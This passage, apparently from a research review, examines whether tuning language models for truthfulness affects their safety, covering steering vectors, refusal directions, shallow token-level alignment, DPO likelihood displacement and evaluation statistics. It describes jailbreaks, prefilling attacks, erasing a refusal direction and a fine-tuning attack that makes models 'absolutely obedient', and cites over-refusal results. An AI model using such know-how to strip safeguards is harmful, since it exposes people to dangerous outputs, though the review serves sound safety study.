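A large enough push in any direction might disrupt refusal, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run the obvious control of steering equally far in random directions. They also steered only one step towards hallucination. If refusal had collapsed at +5 as it did at −5, the likely cause would be the size of the push rather than truthfulness.

Steering for unrelated purposes can do similar damage. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) covers six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and simple, template-based jailbreaks. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its ASR from 4% to 42%. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct was steered only to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, but some harmful requests became hard to tell from harmless ones inside the steered model.

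Size can't fully explain the effect, however, because direction matters too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that, across the behaviors it tested, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57% and lowered it by up to 50%. The change correlated with how much the steering vector overlapped with the model's refusal direction, a pattern of activity that accompanies refusals. A truthfulness vector could therefore weaken refusal because it happens to overlap with that direction. That effect would be specific to one vector in one model, and another way of making the model truthful might avoid it.

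Gentler steering seems to do less harm. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on three small models and discarded any setting that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. When hallucination steering worked under this restriction, it reduced hallucination modestly. Its side effects were generally small, apart from changes in bias and in political views, which moved left in some models and right in others. The mild settings in Mahmoud and colleagues' table also changed little, for better or worse.

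### Results that point the other way

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a different method. They asked six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then used a simple classifier to find the neurons whose activity best predicted a wrong answer, which were fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons.

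Gao and colleagues next multiplied the activity of those neurons by factors of 0 to 3. Turning them up generally made the models accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers under pushback and comply with jailbreaks. Turning them down generally had the opposite effect, though some models' jailbreak rates changed unevenly between the extremes. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model that hallucinates less should also be harder to jailbreak.

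Turning these neurons down may not make a model more truthful, though. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. The neurons it found also predicted wrong answers, but switching them off slightly lowered accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2% on general trivia and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Some of the drop could come from the model declining to guess, because the study marked explicit refusals as wrong. The neurons also weren't unique, since 19 of the 22 found in one model were strongly correlated with others that the classifier had not selected.

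The two teams may have changed different things. Mahmoud and colleagues derived their direction from popular misconceptions, and moving away from it made the model more forthcoming. Gao and colleagues' neurons are associated with answering a question whether or not the model knows the answer, and damping them seems to make the model more reserved. The tests also differ in what counts as an improvement. In one of their four benchmarks, Gao and colleagues treat following a passage that contradicts known facts as over-compliance. Siu and colleagues use the same source of questions but count this as correct because the answer is faithful to the passage.

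The largest gains come from models that take images as well as text. In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied two existing fixes for hallucination, OPERA and VCD, to LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Both fixes change how the model selects words without changing its weights. On one test of visual reasoning, OPERA raised LLaVA's share of correct answers from 19.6% to 42.8%. This table shows how the fixes affected two jailbreaks, FigStep and MML.

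| Attack success rate (%) | No fix | OPERA | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, FigStep | 82.2 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MML | 86.4 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, FigStep | 74.8 | 27.4 | 25.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, MML | 85.4 | 45.0 | 41.8 |

These drops are nearly as large as those from AdaShield, a prompt meant to block jailbreaks, which cut ASR to between 24% and 37%. But FigStep puts the harmful request in an image as text, and both fixes alter how the model uses the image. The model may therefore fail to comply because it has trouble reading the request, rather than because it refuses. Ruling this out would require presenting harmless requests in the same way and checking whether the model still answers them.

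Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which is that hallucinations and jailbreaks are similar optimization problems, but it needs some generous assumptions. Their argument that the two losses converge assumes a weighting term, λ, is close to zero, while their argument that the gradients align requires λ to be large. In their experiments, the gradients were very similar (above 0.93 on a scale that runs to 1) at every λ they tried, but those experiments used 50 text-only questions and offer little evidence about why the fixes stopped attacks through images.

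### What happens when training changes the weights

Except for the commonsense fine-tuning, all the results so far come from editing a model while it runs. Preference tuning changes the weights gradually, over many examples, so its effects could differ.

Training a model to make things up seems to weaken refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on answers full of invented facts and, separately, on sycophantic answers. They then repeated the training with "preventative steering", which adds a hallucination or sycophancy vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should change the weights less to produce it.

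| Model | HarmBench ASR after sycophancy data (%) | ASR after hallucination data (%) | ASR after hallucination data with steering (%) | Hallucination score with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

Fine-tuning on hallucinations made all three models far easier to exploit than fine-tuning on flattery did. One reason may be that a model trained on invented answers learns never to decline a question, which would support Gao and colleagues' idea of a shared tendency to answer.

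In the last two columns, steering restored most of the lost refusals, but the models kept hallucinating. The Llama model's ASR fell by almost two-thirds, yet its hallucination score was 94.6%. Refusal can evidently recover without truthfulness, even when the same data damaged both. Each figure comes from a single run, and refusal didn't recover on every test. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

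Training on true answers does not necessarily make a model safer. In OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, only the wrong answers did harm, but an ordinary chat model is already fairly truthful, so correct answers can improve it less than false ones can damage it. Extra training on accuracy even made Wu and colleagues' reward model somewhat more likely to prefer jailbroken answers.

The preventative steering against sycophancy made all three models less sycophantic but had no consistent effect on safety. Llama's HarmBench attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts fell. The larger Qwen model's compliance with those prompts rose from 42% to 59%, while its HarmBench attack success rate stayed level.

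#### Factuality as a goal in pretraining

A study from Meta, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), comes closer to preference tuning for truthfulness. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter base model using DPO. The model read part of a document and wrote 16 continuations, a judge model scored them, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best to the worst. In separate runs, the judge rewarded quality alone, quality and factuality, or quality and safety. For safety, the candidates also included the document's original text.

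| Goal of the comparisons | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Quality | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Quality and factuality | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Quality and safety | 38.0 | 91.1 |

Optimizing for factuality contributed only about 0.2 points to safety. Safety improved by 8 points, but optimizing for quality alone produced almost the same gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that developers who want both factuality and safety have to reward both. Factuality rose by 14 points over the quality-only run without any loss of safety, which is good evidence against a universal trade-off between the two.

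Factuality fell in the safety run, but by less than the table suggests. That run used a different set of documents, chosen to include unsafe ones, and ordinary pretraining on them had already lowered factuality to 40.8. The comparisons therefore lowered it by about 3 more points.

This study mostly measures safety by whether the model continues a nasty passage acceptably. A base model has hardly any trained refusals to lose, so the result doesn't show what factuality tuning would do to a chat model. It does show that training a model to prefer true statements doesn't by itself make its writing more harmful.

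#### Consistency training

In both sycophancy and jailbreaks, a model that would respond well to a plain prompt responds badly once the prompt contains something extra, such as the user's opinion or a role-play. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) address both by recording the model's answer to the plain prompt and training it to give the same answer to the altered one. In a variant, they match the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its words.

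The word-matching version made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash much harder to jailbreak, cutting the attack success rate on the ClearHarm benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also increased over-refusal. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98% to 73%. Matching activations had smaller effects, leaving the attack success rate at 52.2% and the share of harmless prompts answered at 95%. Word-matching also reduced sycophancy, raising the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%.

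Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks and tested each only on its own problem, so their results don't show whether reducing sycophancy prevents jailbreaks. The jailbreak results are the intended effect of training on jailbreaks. They also tried DPO, with the answer to the plain prompt as the chosen response and the answer to the altered prompt as the rejected one. Against jailbreaks, DPO worked about as well as word-matching on Gemini but caused even more over-refusal. On sycophancy, it lowered resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%. Pairs meant to reduce a behavior can increase it, which is a reason to distrust predictions about behaviors the pairs don't cover.

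### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these experiments tuned a chat model on pairs of true and false answers and then tried to jailbreak it. Doing so would be fairly cheap. A team could take the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model as it stood after SFT, collect several thousand factual questions with no harmful content, and run DPO on four sets of pairs:

- **Recall:** a correct answer chosen over a wrong one.
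- **Abstention:** "I don't know" chosen over a confident wrong answer, on questions the model usually gets wrong.
- **Reversed recall:** the recall pairs with their labels swapped.
- **Control:** two correct answers, with the chosen one picked at random.

Apart from the abstentions, chosen and rejected answers should match in length and tone, or the model may learn differences in length and tone instead. The team should also compare the four models at points where they have moved equally far from the SFT model, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Otherwise, a difference in refusal could come from how far each model moved or from chance.

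Each model would then be tested on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful. The harmless requests matter most for the abstention model, which might simply over-refuse. Experts should also check a sample of the harmful answers for accuracy, because a model with better recall could give an attacker more useful instructions even if it refused as often as before.

If the recall model became easier to jailbreak than the control and the reversed model didn't, Mahmoud and colleagues' trade-off would extend to preference tuning. If the abstention model resisted more jailbreaks and still answered the harmless requests, that would favor Gao and colleagues' account, in which hallucination and harmful compliance share a cause. If all four models lost about the same amount of resistance, the damage would come from further tuning itself.

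## What changes inside the model?

Preference pairs about recipes and algebra can make a model easier to jailbreak only if something inside the model connects that training to its safety behaviour. Some explanations concern what the safety behaviour depends on, such as a few internal directions or the first words of an answer. Others concern what weakens it, such as a quirk of the DPO loss, a shift back towards pretrained behaviour, or a change in the character that the model plays. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a change of character might make the model less safe by weakening its internal signal for refusal.

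### A refusal direction that tuning can move

Researchers treat a model's activations as the coordinates of a point, so a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

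$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and several token positions, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. To erase it from an activation *x*, they removed the part of *x* that lies along it:

$$x'=x-(\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga with *r* added, it replied that the information could be dangerous. When Arditi and colleagues built the erasure into Qwen 7B's weights, its ASR on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 79.2%.

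General tuning changes the same weights that produce and use this signal. If the signal weakens, the model should refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Tülu 3's scores partly fit this, since its XSTest score rose during DPO while its HarmBench score fell.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during SFT on about 17,000 examples of reasoning and everyday instructions. It drifted in all three chat models they tested, most sharply in the first of ten passes over the data. They then penalized changes in how far the activations on each training answer extend along the original refusal direction. The table also includes SWAT, an earlier defense that does not use this direction and first trains the parts of the model that matter least for safety.

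| Average ASR (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty, early passes only | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
| SWAT | 27.8 | 31.4 | 55.9 |

The penalty left accuracy on the reasoning task within a point of ordinary tuning. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation between drift and harm, because Du and colleagues penalized the drift and safety improved. But any penalty somewhat limits how much tuning changes a model, and penalizing a random direction would show how much of the benefit comes from that limit alone. On Llama 3, the mild penalty barely helped and SWAT did better than either version, so drift in this direction is probably only part of the cause.

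*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of "drift". Harmful prompts may stop activating the region that triggers refusal, the region itself may rotate, or harmful prompts may end up near its edge, where a small disturbance pushes them out. The third would explain why a tuned model still refuses plainly harmful requests but complies with disguised ones.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on an artificial language in which tasks and objects combine into safe or unsafe requests, much as "design" combines with "cycle" or "bomb", and checked the results on Llama models. Safety training, whether by SFT, DPO or unlearning, made only small changes to the weights, and these mainly affected unsafe inputs. Jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, so the changes didn't affect them in the same way. This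 suggests that some harmful prompts lie near the boundary between what the model treats as safe and unsafe. A slight shift in that boundary could therefore let more jailbreaks through while the model still refused blatant requests.

Refusal also involves more than one direction inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacked an ability, and found distinct directions for them. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that families of directions can control refusal and that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful.

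The amount of movement also doesn't tell us whether safety will rise or fall. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using SFT, SFT on written-out reasoning about safety, or ORPO. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. All the models became safer on StrongREJECT's prompts, which Nguyen and colleagues presented both plainly and in six disguises.

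| StrongREJECT ASR / over-refusal on XSTest (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| SFT | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

The training data included thousands of safety examples, so these gains were intended. ORPO also used a different set of prompts, so its low ASR is hard to attribute to the loss function. The refusal direction moved during this training, which improved safety, and it also moved when Du and colleagues' models lost safety. Predicting a side effect from the refusal direction therefore requires measuring how strongly harmful prompts activate it, as well as how far it has rotated.

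### The first words of the answer

Most refusals open in one of a few ways. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little beyond these openings. When they wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had received no safety training, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model can learn from pretraining alone that text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions for a bomb.

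When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. They also compared the next-token probabilities of the chat models and their base versions on harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

If safety depends on a few words, a little training on other openings could undo it. Everyday instruction data consists of answers that get straight on with the task, and preference data may reward the more direct of two openings, as in the egg example. To test this idea, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with a loss that protects the early tokens:

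$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The sum runs over the tokens *y_t* of the example answer, and π_aligned is the chat model before fine-tuning. A large β_t weakens the upward push on a token once its probability has risen above its original value. In the paper, β_t is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has doubled a token's probability, the loss pushes it up 40% as hard as ordinary SFT would when β_t is 2, and 97% as hard when β_t is 0.1.

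Ordinary fine-tuning on chat summaries raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protected tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rate was 15.4% without the protected tokens and 3.2% with them. This is strong evidence that the opening words matter in Llama 2, but a uniform opening can't be enough to make a model's safety fragile. Gemma 7B's chat version opened its refusals just as uniformly, with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases, yet the same benign datasets barely affected its safety.

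DPO aimed at safety seems similarly shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much DPO reduced the probability of each token in unsafe answers. Introducing the training pairs in stages reduced these probabilities about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

The model's internal signs that an answer is harmful don't fade in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that they grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer, provided that researchers read them at special tokens inserted into the text. A model can apparently detect that its answer is harmful and still continue it.

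### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely. Suppose training starts from the reference model, with β at 0.1, and changes the log-probabilities of two answers as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −10 | −12 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −11 | −20 |
| Gap | 1 | 8 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.403 |

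This lowers the DPO loss, even though it makes the chosen answer 7.4 times less likely and the rejected one about 8,100 times less likely. Their combined probability falls from about 62 in a million to about 6. Since probabilities sum to one, the other 56 in a million goes to answers that nobody ranked, and the loss doesn't measure whether those answers are any good.

DPO also does little to correct the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that the weight DPO gives a pair shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens. In this example the weight has dropped by a third, even though the chosen answer is less likely than when training began.

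Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, explain which tokens become more likely when preference tuning makes the preferred response less likely. A model stores a vector for each token and scores a possible next token by how well its vector matches the current activations. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the activations along the difference between their vectors. If the tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining difference may point towards a token with an unrelated or even opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo 1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

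Their main experiment did the same with refusals. For each harmful prompt from SORRY-Bench, they sampled two answers from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than compliance. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Although the only purpose of this training was to make the models refuse, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma 2B. The rate fell similarly on prompts outside the training set.

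Razin and colleagues traced the fall to pairs whose answers were too alike, which they identified with a score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

*H⁺* and *H⁻* are the sums of the model's final activations over the chosen and the rejected answer. The higher the score, the more the chosen answer's probability tends to fall. Running DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made the models refuse more than before. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, though it raised them less.

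General preference data could cause the same problem if it includes harmful prompts. When GPT-4o rated responses for Tülu 3's preference data, it must often have had to pick the better of two refusals. But displacement should do the most damage on prompts like those in the training pairs, and Tülu 3's safety declined least on such prompts.

Displacement also can't explain safety losses under SFT, which only raises the probability of its example answers. Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be harmless in much general tuning, since DPO usually improves general skills. Displacement could help explain why ORPO, which contains an SFT term, sometimes keeps ASR lower than DPO does.

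### A pull back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so its influence may reassert itself once safety training stops. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs in series. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. In their analogy, the amount of data sets the stiffness:

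$$F\propto |\mathcal{D}_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathcal{D}_i})$$

𝒟ᵢ is either the pretraining data or the safety data, and Δ*D*_KL is how much further the model moves from it after new tuning. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as safety training, new tuning would move the model a thousand times further from the safety data than from the pretraining data. The derivation treats the model as having learned from all the data at once. Real training happens in stages, and a small recent dataset can outweigh a large old one, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

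In one of two tests of the idea, Ji and colleagues saved versions of a model during SFT and trained them on each other's answers. In every comparison, training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The later version had already passed through the earlier state, which may be enough to explain its lower loss.

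In the other test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster at first, and then the decline slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second stage rewarded unsafe answers directly, so this experiment doesn't show that harmless preference data would cause the same decline.

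Results from general tuning fit the elasticity theory poorly. Tülu 3's chat scores rose sharply during DPO. Base models are bad at chat, so the model as a whole didn't return to its pretrained behavior, though its safety may have. Under the theory, the 70B version should have lost noticeably more safety than the 8B version, but it lost slightly less. The theory also doesn't predict the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw in later passes over benign data.

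### A change of character

A model that learns to answer every question promptly might learn more generally that it is an assistant that never refuses. Pretraining text describes many kinds of people and machines, and a few consistent examples could be enough to select one of them. The model would then act as that character even on requests unlike any in the training data. The emergent misalignment in some helpful-only models looks like an extreme case. Olmo 3's increase in sycophancy may be a milder one, because it came from preference pairs with almost no examples of sycophancy.

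Qi and colleagues ran a direct test of this kind, though they designed it as an attack. They trained chat models to describe themselves as absolutely obedient agents and to begin every answer with an affirmative phrase. The rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 79.5% in Llama 2 and to 83.6% in Gemma. When they repeated the training with the first five tokens of each answer protected, the rates were only 8.1% and 9.1%. Most of the increase may therefore have come from the affirmative openings rather than an obedient character. It's also possible that protecting those tokens stopped the models from learning the character.

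The explanation predicts that traits change together, but they often don't. For example, Tang and colleagues' steering against sycophancy had no consistent effect on safety. If these models do contain an "eager assistant", its tendencies to flatter users and to help with harmful requests seem partly separate. Mahmoud and colleagues linked some attention heads to both hallucination and refusal, which fits better with a narrower tendency to always produce an answer.

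### Safety that remains but no longer decides the answer

Several 2026 studies examine whether tuning erases what safety training put in or only stops it from working. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. After they fine-tuned chat models on just 100 Alpaca examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from zero to 85.7% in a version with 256 extra safety examples.

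They then decoded the model's activations at each layer and compared its scores for words that begin a refusal with its scores for words that begin a compliant answer. In the damaged model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. They conclude that the model still recognizes harm but that tuning has broken the "routing" from recognition to refusal.

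To find where refusal fails, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's output at the first word of the answer restored 96.9% of the refusal score's lead. Such a high figure is expected, because almost no computation follows the final layer, so the copied activations nearly determine the next word. Copies at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. It suggests that the damaged model's later layers turn a state that once led to refusal into compliance.

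Repair was also easy, as ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. In a version with 10,000 safety examples, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the safety knowledge survived. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop from an apologetic opening in a base model that had no safety training. The prefix test therefore can't distinguish surviving safety knowledge from a general tendency of language models to follow an apology with a refusal.

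The tuning was also harsh, updating all the weights and lowering the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After LoRA tuning on the same 100 examples, the original chat model gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time, although this rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Qwen 2.5 7B provides better evidence that safety breaks before other abilities do. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

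Guo and colleagues also tested whether a few troublesome examples were responsible. They tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful training data. The rate of harmful answers still reached 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* gives the choice of examples a larger role. As Qwen3 8B's weights drifted during tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The two results are compatible if almost any data causes some drift and certain examples cause more.

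Li, Si and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for reasoning models in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They studied small Llama and Qwen models trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama version gave harmful answers to 29% of AdvBench prompts, but only 1% when the prompt included examples of good behavior. With those examples, its accuracy on school maths also fell from 88% to 77%. Removing the neurons most important for reasoning clearly reduced harmful answers, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. They conclude that reasoning had masked the original safety mechanisms.

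Two details weaken that conclusion. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had aligned these models before the reasoning training, so it's unclear what original mechanism there was to mask. Also, when removing neurons, they spared any that mattered on a safety dataset built from AdvBench, then used AdvBench as one of their two tests. Their control removed neurons at random without sparing those safety neurons, and a fairer one would have spared them too.

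### Which explanations allow for gains

A good explanation should also cover cases in which safety improves, as it did in Qwen3 4B after tuning on maths. The refusal direction can easily explain such cases, because tuning could strengthen the signal as well as weaken it. But a stronger signal should also increase over-refusal, so it can't by itself explain gains like Gemma 2 9B's in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where reasoning examples cut ASR from 72.1% to 7.9% and over-refusal stayed below 1%. That model must have got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, unless the search for stock refusal phrases missed some of its refusals.

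If safety depends on the opening words of an answer, training on any data that makes cautious openings more likely should improve it. But the gain should largely disappear when an attacker writes the start of the answer.

Displacement could in principle make a model refuse more. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probabilities of "No" and "Never" rose. In their refusal experiment, however, the models refused less even after training on pairs in which both answers were compliant.

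A pull towards the pretrained model's behaviour can improve safety only if the base model behaves more safely than the model being tuned. This could happen, since some recent base models refuse harmful requests after tuning only on maths. It looks unlikely for most models, given that the three base models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had attack success rates of 33% to 72%.

The character explanation allows for safety gains whenever the preferred answers suggest a careful assistant. That would fit the small gains in Plaut's agents after training on GPT-5 mini's helpfulness ratings. But the explanation can fit almost any result unless researchers describe the character before they test the model. For instance, they could have a judge rate the chosen and rejected answers for eagerness and caution, then predict the change in refusals from those ratings alone.

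### How to separate the explanations

Tülu 3 8B is a good test case because it lost so much jailbreak resistance in one DPO stage. A team could reverse or prevent one suspected change at a time and see how much of that resistance comes back.

| Intervention | Explanation that predicts recovery | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the tuned model's activations along the refusal direction to their values before DPO | Refusal direction | Reset a random direction by the same amount |
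| Let the model from before DPO write the first five tokens, then let the tuned model continue | Opening words | Let the earlier model write five tokens later in the answer |
| Repeat DPO without the pairs whose answers are most alike | Likelihood displacement | Remove the same number of random pairs |
| Repeat SFT and DPO on a base model with less pretraining | Pull towards pretraining | Compare versions with equal safety after SFT |
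| Rewrite the pairs so that both answers are equally eager, then repeat DPO | Change of character | Rewrite them without changing their tone |

The first two interventions might both work, since a weak refusal signal could change the opening words. The team should then check whether resetting the direction also restores the original openings. If it does, the changed openings are a result of the weak signal. If jailbreak resistance returns only when the earlier model writes the openings, the refusal direction is probably not the main cause of the lost resistance.

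The same tests should include a case where safety improved, such as Qwen3 4B after maths training. That model was trained with SFT, so the team would first need to turn the maths problems into preference pairs and confirm that DPO also improves safety. Resetting the refusal direction should then remove the gain, just as it should reverse the loss in Tülu 3. If resetting worked in only one of the two cases, gains and losses would need different explanations.

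## Do the side effects repeat across runs, models and tests?

A side effect is useful to a developer, or worth guarding against, only if it recurs with a new random seed, another model and another set of test prompts. Many results so far rest on one training run and a few hundred prompts. An experiment that small can show a difference of several points by chance, so the first step is to establish how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

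### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a team tries 200 harmful prompts on a model and gets an ASR of 10%. The standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 200, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval is about 6% to 14%. To compare two models, the team needs roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts for each. Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two true rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 prompts per model if each model gets its own random sample. Few studies use that many. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that the usual datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some papers test on as few as 40.

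Giving both models the same prompts makes a difference between them much easier to detect, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both and neither model can draw more hard prompts than the other. The number of prompts needed then depends on how many change outcome between the models. If 7% go from refused to answered and 2% go the other way, the net rise is 5 points, and about 275 prompts are enough to detect it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can account for the shared prompts when calculating a sample size.

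Similar prompts provide less independent evidence than distinct ones. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each and treated them as 30 observations, not 180. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, enough to reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. After tuning on correct medical advice, Qwen3.5-9B refused 78.6% of those requests, down from 87.1%. An 8.5-point drop would matter to any developer, but the test was too small to confirm it.

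### Asking the same model again

A chatbot normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four chat models 876 plainly harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

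| Prompts whose label changed between seeds (%) | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
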